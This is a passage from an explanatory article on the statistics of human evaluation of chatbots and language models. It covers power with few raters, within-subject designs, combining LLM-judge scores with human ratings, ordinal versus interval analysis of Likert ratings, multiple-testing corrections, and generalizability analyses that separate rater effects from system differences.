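Even this is probably too favourable to a three-rater study. The simulation used the large-sample significance threshold of t = 1.96, but a paired test on three raters' averages needs a t of 4.30, so a study that controlled its false positives properly would detect less. The simulation also uses a convenience sample of datasets and treats ratings as normally distributed, which Card and colleagues acknowledge is imperfect. The finding that typical studies were underpowered doesn't depend on the exact figures, but the minimum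 detectable effect could be noticeably different for another task.

The systems in these papers predate ChatGPT, so the estimates are historical evidence about how chatbots compare. But the study design has hardly changed. The median number of raters was still three in 2024 and 2025. The median number of items rose to 170, but in the high-variance setting this lowers the minimum detectable effect by only about 3%.

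Some researchers have started to report power or plan for it. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which studies whether rewritten legal sentences keep their meaning, includes a standard evaluation form on which the study's power is reported. It reports a power of 0.33 for a comparison of its two best automatic metrics, calculated with the online script that Card and colleagues released. Such a form can make a team disclose low power, but the team may already have collected its data. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) instead used simulation to choose its sample size in advance. It defined power as the probability of recovering the correct ranking of systems, estimated this at 0.92 for a sample of 80, and aimed for about 100.

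Recent work on larger panels also suggests that three raters are too few for a stable ranking. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), listeners compared pairs of speech systems for Indian languages. About 200 raters were needed for a ranking of five systems to closely match the full study's ranking, and about 100 for a ranking of seven. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows that a planning method can underestimate the number of raters needed if it doesn't track each rater's habits across items. When the paper's simulations tracked these habits, the best number of raters for one dataset rose from 40 to 100.

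### Having the same people rate both systems

A team can gain power without recruiting more people by having every rater score both systems. Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, gives the relation between the total numbers of people that the two designs need:

$$N_{\text{same people}} = N_{\text{separate groups}} \times \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

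Here ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. The formula divides by two because each person now supplies two ratings. The factor 1 − ρ is the gain from cancelling whatever affects both scores alike, such as a rater's generosity.

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two systems takes 128 people if each person rates only one system. If each person rates both and the two scores are uncorrelated, 64 people are enough, but the study still requires 128 conversations. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 32 people and an exact calculation gives 34.

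Suppose all twenty raters in the A/B study talk to both chatbots and the correlation is 0.5. Power to detect a half-point difference rises from 18% to 56%, and the minimum detectable effect falls from 1.3 points to about 0.66. This requires twenty more conversations. If the team can run only twenty conversations in total, ten raters can have two each, which gives 29% power.

Pairing saves fewer people when their scores for A and B are not positively correlated. The scores may even be negatively correlated if the people who like A's chatty manner are the ones who dislike B's brevity. Lakens also warns that carryover from the first condition to the second can add noise even when the order is random.

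In the simulation by Card and colleagues, three raters were too few even though every simulated rater scored both systems. Comparing each rater's scores for the two systems removes differences in how generous raters are overall, but not differences in how much they favour one system over the other.

Power calculations are also useful for benchmarks with an answer key. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which benchmark developers can use to decide how many questions to commission. The sample consists of questions, so the calculation doesn't include variation between raters.

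### Combining automated and human ratings

A team can also collect fewer human ratings by using the two-stage design from *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. An LLM judge scores all *N* items and people score a random subset of *n*. The design then uses the human scores to correct the judge's average. The paper's author, Jane Paik Kim, shows how to choose *n*.

The team first does an ordinary power calculation to find *n*\*, the number of human ratings it would need without a judge. It then estimates *R*², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores can predict. If every item has the same chance of human review, Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give the number of human ratings:

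$$n = \frac{N(1-R^2)}{N/n^* - R^2}$$

In Kim's example, a study that would need 200 human ratings alone can get the same precision with 65 if the automated judge also scores 2,000 items and *R*² is 0.70. Adding more automated scores helps less and less, because the study always needs at least 200 × (1 − *R*²) human ratings, which is 60. Having people rate mainly the kinds of item that the judge predicts badly can save up to about 13% more, but only about 2% when some kinds are just moderately harder to predict than others.

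An *R*² of 0.70 means a correlation of 0.84 between predicted and actual ratings, which is high for a judge. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found typical correlations around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. At a correlation of 0.4, *R*² is 0.16, and the same study needs 171 human ratings instead of 65. The judge would save about 15% of the human work.

The team has to estimate *R*² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will have too few human ratings. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The method also treats human ratings as the gold standard and, so far, assumes one human rater, so it doesn't account for differences between raters. If one clinician provides all 65 ratings, the result may be a precise estimate of that clinician's opinion. Studies with three raters have the same weakness in a milder form.

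Live conversations also pose a practical obstacle, because someone has to hold every conversation that the judge scores. With *R*² at 0.70, the 64 ratings per system in the A/B comparison could fall to 21, but only if the judge scored 640 conversations with each chatbot. The method reduces the rating work most when a system can produce outputs without a user, as in summarizing documents. Kim leaves conversations with several turns to future work.

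### When a small study is enough

A small study can serve a researcher who only wants to catch large differences, provided the true gap is larger than the minimum detectable effect. With ten raters per system and a true gap of 1.5 standard deviations, a t-test would detect the gap about nine times in ten, and significant results would exaggerate it only slightly. A gap that large is plausible if one version of a chatbot often fails to answer at all.

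A gap that large is much less plausible between two working chatbots. The best and worst of the four that Smith and colleagues tested were 1.19 points apart. With a standard deviation of one point, a study with ten raters per system would have about a 70% chance of detecting even that gap, and a far smaller chance of detecting a difference between chatbots ranked next to each other. Lakens notes that in psychology, effects of around 0.7 standard deviations include the finding that people become aggressive when provoked. If a study can only detect effects of that size, researchers may learn little from it that they hadn't already noticed.

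A team can therefore check the defence before collecting data. It can calculate the minimum detectable effect for the number of raters it can afford, then compare that effect with the gaps between similar systems in earlier studies, preferably large ones. If most of those gaps are smaller, a non-significant result will be uninformative and a significant one will probably exaggerate the difference.

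A small pilot is a poor substitute for this comparison. Its estimate of the gap is imprecise, and teams tend to continue only when the pilot looks promising, so the estimates they rely on are too high. Lakens describes a published experiment with three conditions whose result, taken at face value, implies that a follow-up needs 17 people per condition. A correction that assumes only significant results are published raises this to 73. A team also can't start small and keep adding raters until p drops below 0.05, because this will eventually produce a significant result even if the chatbots are equal. Adding raters in stages requires a stopping rule that allows for the repeated tests.

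A small study can still help a team that has to choose between A and B even if the evidence is weak. If A is truly half a point better, picking the chatbot with the higher average rating will be right in about 87% of studies with ten raters per system, although only 18% of those studies will find a significant difference. If A is only a tenth of a point better, the choice will be right just 59% of the time, but a wrong choice also does less harm. The team can report the gap with its confidence interval and publish the individual ratings, so that others can combine them with later studies.

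## Likert ratings and t-tests under simulation

When a team picks the chatbot with the higher average rating, its choice depends on the numbers assigned to the answer categories as well as on the raters' answers. Suppose two people rate chatbots C and D. C gets 4 and 4, and D gets 5 and 2, so C wins by 4.0 to 3.5. If the top category counted as 8 instead of 5, D would win by 5.0 to 4.0, even though the answers and the order of the categories would be the same.

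Likert ratings are ordinal data, which have an order but no known distances between values. Interval data have both. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021) gives the example of temperatures read from a mercury thermometer. Someone can check with a ruler that the mercury moves twice as far between the freezer and the fridge as between the fridge and the living room. There is no comparable way to measure satisfaction, so the step from 3 to 4 may be larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5.

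The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who drew this distinction in 1946, argued that researchers should only use statistics whose results don't depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. For ordinal data, that allows medians and tests based on ranks, but not means or t-tests. Williams illustrates this with four people's answers to a question about life satisfaction. If the researcher numbers the possible answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, a t-test comparing the two pet owners with the other two people gives a p-value of 0.106. If the numbers are 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,002, the p-value is below 0.001. The Mann–Whitney test, which uses only ranks, gives 0.33 both times.

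### A hidden opinion cut by thresholds

Ordinal regression avoids assigning numbers to the categories. It assumes that each rater has an opinion somewhere on a continuous scale, which nobody can observe, and that four thresholds cut this scale into five categories. An opinion between the third and fourth thresholds produces a 4. If opinions of a system follow a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a rating *k* is

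$$P(\text{rating}=k)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1}-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here τ stands for the thresholds, and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The lowest category has a lower limit of minus infinity, and the highest has an upper limit of plus infinity. The model estimates the thresholds from the ratings, so the steps don't have to be equal. We compare two systems by the difference between their values of μ. This version is called an ordered probit model. A mixed-effects version adds terms for individual raters and items.

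Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data*, measured how much statistical power researchers lose by ignoring that ratings are ordinal. They fitted ordered probit models to existing sets of ratings, mostly on six-point scales, and used the fitted thresholds and variances to simulate new studies. Each simulated study compared two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 items per system and three or ten ratings per item. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between thresholds to the full distance. They ran 100 studies for each combination of settings and analysed each study with both an ordinal mixed-effects model and a linear one of the kind Card and colleagues had used, which treats ratings as interval data.

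The ordinal model was more likely than the linear model to detect the difference in every setting, especially when the difference was small and the ratings varied a lot. With 50 items, it had about as much power as the linear model had with 100. In the real datasets, 9 of 12 estimated differences between systems were below 0.46 on the hidden scale. With 100 items and three ratings per item, a study needed the ordinal model to detect a difference of 0.46 with 80% power, unless the variance was low.

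This comparison favours the ordinal model, because Howcroft and Rieser generated the ratings from one. With 100 runs per setting, each power figure has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Every simulated study contained a true difference, so the figures don't show whether either model would produce too many false positives. A study with 100 items per system and three ratings per item needed about 24 raters rather than three, because each simulated rater scored only 25 items.

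Treating ordinal data as interval can reduce power. Liddell and Kruschke's *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018) shows that it can also cause false alarms, in which a test finds a difference that doesn't exist, and reversals, in which the better system gets the lower average. One cause is that a five-point scale has a maximum, so a rater who is delighted and a rater who is merely pleased may both give a 5.

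Suppose the thresholds lie at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and opinions of A and B both average 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1 for A and 2 for B. The scale stops at 5, only one point above the mean, so it cuts off more of the high opinions of B than of the low ones.

| Average opinion of A | Average opinion of B | Average rating of A | Average rating of B | Error in comparing the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
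| 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.93 | 3.67 | False alarm |
| 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.93 | 3.85 | Reversal |
| 4.0 | 4.43 | 3.93 | 3.93 | Missed difference |

When raters' opinions of both systems average 4.0, the ratings have standard deviations of 0.92 and 1.38, about as far apart as the 0.8 and 1.3 that Smith and colleagues found among their chatbots. A t-test would then report a significant difference in about 8% of studies with ten raters per system, instead of 5%, and in about 35% of studies with 100 per system. More raters make the false alarm more likely because the average ratings differ even though the average opinions don't.

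An ordinal regression can also get this example wrong if it assumes the same spread of opinions for every system, as Howcroft and Rieser's model does. The analyst needs a version that estimates a separate spread for each system.

### Ordinal regression in human–computer interaction

Every psychology article in Liddell and Kruschke's survey that analysed ordinal data treated it as interval. The lecture slides *Ordinal Models* give the number of articles as 68. Researchers in human–computer interaction are more divided. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from the field's main conference in 2024. Of 309 comparisons between pairs of groups, 84 used a t-test and 95 used one of the two Wilcoxon rank tests. The papers used ordinal regression only ten times.

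Syiem and Velloso argue that ordinal regression should become the standard method. Rank tests discard information and can miss real effects, and few accessible versions exist for experiments that vary several factors at once. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a popular rank test for studies in which each person rates both systems, also depends on the numbers assigned to the categories. It subtracts one score from the other before ranking the differences, so it treats a change from 1 to 3 as larger than a change from 4 to 5. If the top category were numbered 8 instead of 5, the second change would be larger. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares separate groups and is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney test, doesn't have this problem.

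The review documents what researchers do but doesn't reanalyse their data to see how many conclusions would change. Syiem and Velloso also accept that treating ordinal data as interval is unlikely to be a problem in itself if researchers state the assumption and its possible drawbacks.

### The defence of averages and t-tests

Williams rejects Stevens's rules for reasons that also apply to chatbot ratings. A researcher who numbers four possible answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 may not care whether the result would hold if they were numbered 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,002. Stevens also defined interval measurement so loosely that asking people to compare differences in film quality would qualify, which makes it a poor basis for banning tests. Finally, the mathematical assumptions of a t-test concern how the data are distributed, not their level of measurement.

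Whether the false alarm in the table is an error therefore depends on the claim. A company would be right to claim that A has a higher average on a 1-to-5 satisfaction question, but wrong to claim that people think more highly of A. Williams agrees with Liddell and Kruschke that when a researcher wants to measure a hidden opinion, the ends of the scale introduce an error that depends on the opinion itself, which can violate the assumptions of the test.

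Another defence is that the errors are usually small. Jones (2021) notes that researchers often analyse Likert ratings with linear models with little harm, particularly when there are five or more categories. However, Jones also cites Liddell and Kruschke's work as evidence that this can cause serious errors.

T-tests are easier to justify for a scale in Likert's original sense, which combines a person's answers to several related statements. Researchers validate such a scale by checking, for example, that its statements measure the same quality and that its totals correspond to other measures of that quality. The System Usability Scale, with ten statements, is a common example. Eight statements written for one chatbot study are not a validated scale, even if each has five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

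According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers largely agree that single Likert questions are unsuitable for methods that assume equal steps between answers, but still disagree about multi-question scales. Defenders of the t-test point out that it works well on totals. Eight statements rated from 1 to 5 give totals from 8 to 40, and these are usually closer to normally distributed than answers to a single question.

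Williams replies that adding up answers changes the shape of the distribution but provides no evidence that the steps are equal. It also doesn't remove the ceiling effect. If eight statements all behaved like the question in the table, A and B would still average 3.93 and 3.67 when opinions of them were equal. The extra statements would reduce the noise, so a t-test would be more likely to produce a false positive.

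### Which methods keep their error rates

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) provides some of the best evidence for the t-test. The paper introduces evalstats, a program that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations. To select those methods, Arawjo simulated evaluations in which two or more systems handle the same items. For Likert data, the simulations included ratings clustered at one end of the scale and ratings split between the two extremes.

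The table shows average results for Likert ratings of two systems at a significance threshold of 0.05, with power averaged over true differences of 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations.

| Method | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 4.7% | 49% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 4.1% | 47% |
| Sign test | 2.5% | 41% |
| Bootstrap | 5.7% | 52% |

The sign test only counts how often each system scores higher. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed ratings to estimate how much a result would vary. The t-test kept to its stated error rate and had slightly more power than the signed-rank test. Arawjo still recommends the signed-rank test because it is more conservative in small samples and doesn't assume normally distributed data. Syiem and Velloso's objection to subtracting ordinal scores also applies to this recommendation.

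These results are compatible with Liddell and Kruschke's. Arawjo simulated equal systems by drawing both systems' Likert ratings from the same distribution. Liddell and Kruschke's false alarms arise when two systems have the same average opinion but different distributions of ratings. So a t-test on five-point ratings can reliably detect whether two systems' ratings differ at all, but still mislead about which system people think more highly of.

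In simulations, ordinary t-intervals for the difference between two Likert averages contained the true value 94.7% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Bootstrap intervals did so 93.2% of the time, and only 91.3% with 15 items. Arawjo recommends a Bayesian interval, which contained the true value 95.2% of the time and was narrower than the t-interval. With yes/no judgements, bootstrap intervals contained the true difference only 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100, while an interval devised by Bonett and Price did so 97% to 99% of the time. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100 items.

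The simulations treat items as the sample, so they don't test whether a result from three raters extends to other raters. Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo hasn't validated the tool's intervals for differences between separate groups, the kind of comparison in the A/B study.

The paper warns mainly about tests on LLM judges' scores. For Likert data, false positives were most common when a judge's agreement with people was about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. This can happen because a judge that consistently favours one system's style may otherwise make few random errors, so its bias shows up in the test as a difference between systems. Correcting the judge's scores with human ratings of a random subset, as Kim's method does, kept false positives near 5%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per system for this correction.

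### When the choice of test changes the conclusion

These twenty ratings roughly match the A/B study, with averages of 4.0 and 3.5 and standard deviations just above 1:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters of A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Raters of B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The t-test gives p = 0.31, and the Mann–Whitney test gives about 0.3. If the top category is scored as 8, the t-test still gives 0.31. Neither the choice of test nor this change in scoring affects the conclusion.

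A has the higher average under any numbering that keeps the categories in order, because for each rating, at least as many people gave A that rating or higher as gave it to B. Four people gave A a 5, compared with two for B. Seven gave A at least a 4, compared with five for B, and nine gave A at least a 3, compared with eight for B. Statisticians call this pattern stochastic dominance. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should check for it before comparing averages or ranks.

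A t-test on Likert ratings can mislead, as in this hypothetical example. One hundred Marines and 100 college students rate how often they feel sad, from "never" (1) to "always" (5). The students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75, and both a t-test and a rank test would indicate that students are sad more often. But 30 Marines answer "always", compared with 20 students, while 40 Marines and only 5 students answer "never". If "always" counted as more than 13.7 instead of 5, the Marines would have the higher average. Switching from a t-test to a rank test doesn't help here, because both reduce a complicated difference to a single comparison.

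A chatbot that delights some users and frustrates others could produce the same pattern. Readers can spot the pattern if a study publishes the number of ratings in each category, but not from two averages. In a small study, though, the counts may suggest or hide dominance by chance.

If one system dominates, every test will show a difference in the same direction, and the results can differ only in significance. That matters mostly when p is close to 0.05, or when a study has as few people as Williams's pet example. If neither dominates, the analyst has to decide how much a very bad answer should count against a very good one, because no test can determine that.

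### Whether averages recover preferences

Even if the steps between ratings were equal, people might not prefer the system with the higher average. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) analyses ratings with utility theory, which economists use to describe choices between uncertain outcomes. A user choosing a chatbot doesn't know what its next answer will be, only that some answers are more likely than others. Comparing average ratings assumes that the user prefers the system whose answers are more valuable on average.

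Rounding can give a higher average rating to the system whose answers have the lower average value. Suppose a rater uses a scale from 0 to 5 and always rounds up. The rater values every answer from X at 3.9 and rates each one 4. The rater values half of Y's answers at 3.1 and half at 4.1, and rates them 4 and 5. X has the higher average value, 3.9 against 3.6, but Y has the higher average rating, 4.5 against 4.0. If the scale's steps are equal, such a reversal can occur only when the true averages are less than a point apart, as they often are when a new system slightly improves on an old one.

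People may also care about more than the average rating. A company might reject a chatbot with excellent answers if it occasionally produces something offensive. Combining several people's ratings is also difficult because one rater may use the whole scale while another uses only part of it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on an earlier proof to argue that raters must agree on the best and worst possible outputs before anyone can average their scores. A team can supply examples of both for translation, but an open-ended conversation has no single best reply.

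Their alternative, system-level probabilistic assessment, leaves the weighing to the rater. Each person reads several outputs from both systems, then estimates the percentage chance that X is better than Y. The team averages these estimates and uses a t-test to check whether the average differs from 50%. The method assumes that people's errors in stating their probabilities average to zero. It also assumes that someone who gives X a 70% chance of being better would give Y a 30% chance, and that 50% means indifference.

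Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compared their method with five-point Likert ratings, using 90 crowd workers who read stories by people and by four sizes of the language model GPT-3. Based on earlier research, they expected people to prefer each model to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to have no preference between human stories and the largest model's. Their method recovered all five expected results, while the Likert ratings recovered two.

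The advantage is less clear than these totals suggest. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky used a significance threshold of 0.10. At the usual 0.05, their method would recover four of the five results and the Likert ratings would recover three. They also counted a non-significant result as confirming that people had no preference, but non-significance alone can't confirm that. They argue that a small sample doesn't explain the Likert failures, because power was close to 1 at the observed differences. But a test with that much power at the observed difference would have given a significant result, so chance remains a possible explanation.

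The new method also has practical drawbacks. It gives the probability of a preference but not its size, so a team can't tell whether an improvement is worth paying for. It needs many different raters, and some people are bad at estimating probabilities. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking raters about both X and Y and excluding anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%. Other rating formats avoid some of these problems, and researchers have compared several of them on real chatbots.

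### Fifteen tests at once

Even a test with the right error rate produces false positives when a team uses it repeatedly. Suppose a team asks five questions about its new chatbot and compares the answers with those for three rivals. That makes 15 tests. If all the systems are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is

$$1-0.95^{15}=0.54$$

The tests aren't independent, since they share the new chatbot's ratings and people who find a chatbot engaging also tend to find it helpful. When results are positively correlated, the chance of at least one false positive is usually below 54%. The expected number of false positives is still 0.75, so they come in clusters. A team might then find its chatbot significantly better on four questions and wrongly treat these results as four independent pieces of evidence.

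The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0033 for 15 tests. Holm's correction is less strict but also keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the tests are related. The team sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose the three smallest are 0.001, 0.0034 and 0.012. The first is below 0.0033 and the second is below 0.0036, so both are significant. The third is above 0.0038, so it and all the larger ones are not. Under Bonferroni's correction, the second would not have been significant either.

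Arawjo compared several corrections on simulated Likert data with between 3 and 20 systems, measuring power as how often a method found the best system significantly different from every other. Bonferroni's correction did so in 38% of simulations, Holm's in 39%, and two more elaborate methods, Shaffer's and Romano–Wolf, in about 41%. Arawjo recommends Shaffer's for samples below 30 and usually Romano–Wolf for larger ones, but Holm's is only slightly less powerful and a team can apply it by hand.

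All these corrections make it harder for a small study to detect real differences. With ten raters per system and a standard deviation of one point, a threshold of 0.0033 raises the observed gap needed for significance from 0.94 points to about 1.5. The chance of detecting a true half-point difference falls from 18% to about 3%. If the team names one question and one rival as its main comparison before collecting any ratings, it can test that comparison at 0.05 and report the other 14 as exploratory.

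## Complete rating tables: separating the rater from the chatbot

Even when a t-test keeps its stated error rate, a significant difference between chatbots may come from the people who rated them. Researchers can check for this by splitting each rating into parts due to the chatbot, the rater and the item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, takes this approach from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people.

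The rating that rater *r* gives to system *s* on item *i* is

$$y_{sri} = \mu + S_s + R_r + I_i + (SR)_{sr} + (SI)_{si} + (RI)_{ri} + \varepsilon_{sri}$$

Here μ is the average of all ratings, *S* is the system effect, *R* is the rater's leniency, *I* is the item effect and ε is noise. Card and colleagues used most of these terms, under different letters, in the model for their simulations.

The other three terms are interactions. *SR* is a rater's particular liking for one system, and *SI* is a system's unusual success or failure on one item. *RI*, which the earlier model left out, is a rater's reaction to an item regardless of which system answered it.

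In a complete rating table, every rater scores every system on every item, so a researcher can estimate how much the scores vary because of raters, systems, items and each pairing of these. The exception is a reaction specific to one combination of rater, system and item, which a researcher can't distinguish from noise unless raters score the same output more than once.

### One rater for each system

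Suppose Ann scores all of A's conversations and Ben scores all of B's. With enough conversations, the item terms and the noise average out, and the gap between the two averages approaches

$$(S_A - S_B) + (R_{\text{Ann}} - R_{\text{Ben}}) + \big[(SR)_{A,\text{Ann}} - (SR)_{B,\text{Ben}}\big]$$

Only the first bracket is about the systems in general, and adding more conversations doesn't shrink the other two. If we add half a point to A's quality and take half a point off Ann's leniency, every predicted rating stays the same, so no statistical method can show which explanation is correct.

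A complete table shows how large the error can be. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, audited their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarized a sentence's emotion in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated all eight models' emojis for 290 Bangla sentences on a 1-to-5 scale, giving 6,960 ratings with none missing. The raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The systems' averages ranged only from 3.33 for Grok-4-Fast to 3.67 for Gemma-3-27B, a difference of 0.34 points.

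If the harshest rater had scored only Gemma and the most lenient only Grok, Gemma would have averaged about 3.02 and Grok about 4.17, ignoring interactions. Grok, the bottom system, would have led by 1.15 points, which is the 1.49-point difference in leniency minus Gemma's 0.34-point lead. If each set of 290 ratings had a standard deviation of one point, a t-test would give a t of about 14, and rating more sentences would increase t without correcting the ranking.

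With many raters per system, assigned at random, differences in leniency partly average out. The three raters' averages have a standard deviation of 0.76, which gives a rough idea of how much leniency alone would typically shift the gap between two systems:

| Raters | Typical shift from leniency |
|---|---|
| One for each system | 1.08 points |
| Ten for each system, assigned at random | 0.34 points |
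| 100 for each system, assigned at random | 0.11 points |
| The same raters for both systems | None |

Even with ten raters per system, the typical shift is as large as the whole range of the eight systems' averages.

### The same ratings under two tests

Sadab and Sakhawat compared all eight systems with the F-test used in analysis of variance. The test divides the variation between the systems' averages by the variation expected from a chosen source of noise. If the systems are equal, the ratio is usually around 1.

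The test's result depends on which variation it treats as noise. The first version uses the residual, the variation left after accounting for systems, raters, items and the interactions between pairs of them. According to Sadab and Sakhawat, researchers implicitly do much the same when they average the raters' scores for each item and run a paired test across items. The second version uses the system-by-rater interaction, which measures how much the raters disagree about the systems. This is the appropriate choice if the conclusion should apply to other raters, because a new panel would have its own preferences.

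| | Tested against the residual | Tested against raters' disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All eight systems | F(7,4046) = 18.62, p < 10⁻¹⁶ | F(7,14) = 0.59, p = 0.76 |

The numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom. Eight systems give 7, and with three raters the interaction has 7 × 2 = 14, however many sentences they score. The 4,046 in the first test grows with the number of sentences, so a team can make that test more sensitive by having the same raters score more sentences.

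The pairwise comparisons show the same contrast. A paired test across sentences found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems, or 13 after Holm's correction. With raters as the unit of analysis, no pair differed significantly. All three raters favoured the same system in only five pairs. Raters with no shared preferences would be expected to agree by chance on a quarter of the pairs, or about seven.

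The winner also depended on which raters were included. Gemma came first with all three raters and stayed first when Sadab and Sakhawat removed one of them. Removing one of the other two put Claude-3-Haiku first, and removing the other put Mistral-Large first. Claude ranked third with all three raters but last without one of them. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this by saying that the winner changes whenever any rater is removed.

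### Output length

The raters' disagreement could be traced to emojis. Systems that produced more emojis generally got higher ratings (rank correlation 0.90), and the average number of emojis accounted for 78.7% of the variance between the systems' average ratings. In a mixed-effects model, each extra emoji added 0.159 points to a rating. The gap between the best and worst systems was therefore equivalent to slightly more than two emojis, which gives the paper its title.

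The strength of this preference varied among the three raters. An extra emoji raised one rater's score by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, and had no significant effect on the third's. The first rater's ranking of the systems correlated with output length at 0.95. Because some systems are wordier than others, a preference for length that varies between raters becomes a system-by-rater interaction. Length preferences also matter when developers use ratings to train a chatbot.

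Longer outputs may deserve higher ratings if the extra emojis express the emotion better. To separate length from quality, Sadab and Sakhawat compared systems only where two had used the same number of emojis for the same sentence. In these 2,599 comparisons, Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from sixth place to first and Grok from last to fourth. Gemma still came second, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.12, so the change was closer to a reshuffle than to the reversal the paper describes. The matched cases also aren't a random sample. Gemma averaged nearly five emojis and Grok fewer than three, so the two can only be matched on sentences where at least one of them used an unusual number for that system.

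In a second check, which used no raters, Sadab and Sakhawat trained a simple classifier to recover each sentence's labelled emotion from a system's emojis alone. It did best with emojis from Gemini and Grok, although these two systems used the fewest. This suggests that the raters' preference for longer outputs was not simply a preference for more informative ones, but people would not necessarily choose an informative output.

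### What the audit leaves open

The F of 0.59 does not show that the eight systems are equally good. With three raters and the typical disagreement in this table, two systems must differ by about 0.9 points for a paired test to be significant, nearly three times the gap between the best and worst. A rough 95% confidence interval for Gemma's advantage over Grok runs from −0.6 to 1.3 points, so the data are compatible with a large difference in quality.

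Sadab and Sakhawat also estimated how many raters a reliable ranking would need. They used the generalizability coefficient, which is the share of the variance in the systems' averages that comes from real differences between systems:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{SR}^2}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma_{SI}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{\varepsilon}^2}{n_r n_i}}$$

Each σ² is the variance of one part of the rating, *n*ᵣ is the number of raters and *n*ᵢ is the number of items. Leniency doesn't appear in the formula because it cancels when every rater rates every system. For the three-rater panel, *G* was 0.336. Reaching the conventional target of 0.8 would take 27 raters, and reaching 0.9 would take 70. Adding sentences would hardly help, because the variance from raters' disagreement about systems is divided only by the number of raters. With three raters and unlimited sentences, *G*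 would rise only to about 0.35.

The figure of 27 raters is optimistic because it treats the whole observed spread of the eight averages as real, although some of it comes from having only three raters. Given how much these raters disagree, the averages of eight equally good systems would be expected to have a standard deviation of about 0.15, which is more than the observed 0.12. The standard estimate of the real variance between systems is therefore zero, and if the systems don't differ, adding raters can't make the ranking reliable. If half of the observed variance were real, the formula would require about 60 raters.

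These estimates are imprecise because they come from only three people, all university-educated and of similar age. The task is also unusual, and people may disagree more about whether a few emojis capture a feeling than about whether a chatbot solved their problem. But the raters did not disagree unusually much for text ratings. Their individual leanings on the difference between two systems had a standard deviation of about 0.37 points, compared with 0.44 in the high-variance setting that Card and colleagues based on larger sets of ratings.

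An older study applied a simpler rating equation to real conversations. Kulikov and Miller (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, compared three versions of a chatbot that used the same trained model but searched for replies in different ways. The study also included human conversation partners. In total, 41 raters had about 200 conversations and scored them from 1 to 4. Kulikov and Miller modelled each score as the sum of a system effect, a rater effect and noise, then estimated all the effects together:

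| Conversation partner | Raw average | After adjusting for raters | Uncertainty of adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 | 2.30 | 0.24 |
| Beam search | 2.67 | 2.70 | 0.27 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 | 2.67 | 0.23 |
| Human | 3.62 | 3.37 | 0.22 |

Greedy search picks the most likely next word at each step, while the beam methods keep several candidate replies. The two beam methods swapped ranks after the adjustment, but the 0.03-point gap between them is far smaller than the uncertainty. The equation has no system-by-rater term, so it corrects for harsh raters but not for raters who prefer one version's style.

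Subtracting a fixed amount for leniency also doesn't correct for a rater who uses only part of the scale. A rater who gives only 3s and 4s makes every gap look small, and the gaps stay the same size after the subtraction. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) consider both severity and centrality, the habit of staying near the middle of the scale. They use a Rasch model, a method from educational testing, to separate the quality of an output from the behaviour of its rater.

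### Repeated ratings from the same person

The test against the residual makes a common mistake on a large scale by treating repeated ratings from the same person as independent. Lin (2026) calls this pseudoreplication in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. Lin writes about repeated answers from a language model, but the statistics come from research on people.

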